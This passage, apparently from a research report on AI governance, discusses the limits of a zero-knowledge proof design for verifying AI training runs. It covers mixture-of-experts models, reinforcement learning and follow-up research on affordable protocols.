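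The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few experts, so the specification can't fix the exact computation in advance. The trainer would have to commit to every routing decision, prove that the router picked the experts with the highest scores, and follow a declared rule for ties. Each sampled output would also require checking every expert involved. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, uses eight experts per token.

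In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the proof would have to show that the committed model, with a committed random seed, produced each text. If another model scores the texts, that model needs its own training record. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where answers can be checked with a fixed rule.

These gaps are large because many leading models are mixtures of experts and developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. The design does cover pretraining of dense models, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose partly because every later stage builds on a pretrained model.

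Later work, such as Song's November 2026 system for inference, has so far addressed related problems but has not tested the design. Xia and colleagues list hashing on the network path as an open problem. Cankaya prefers to recompute samples in an isolated room that neither side controls alone, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes the most direct follow-up, a research project by one of the paper's authors. The project aims to design protocols for proving limits on pretraining compute, look for attacks on them and formalise them in proof assistants such as Lean. The applicant says the most likely failure is that secure protocols turn out to be too expensive and affordable ones insecure. The project would then map the trade-off between cost and security, and might prove that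 some combinations are impossible.
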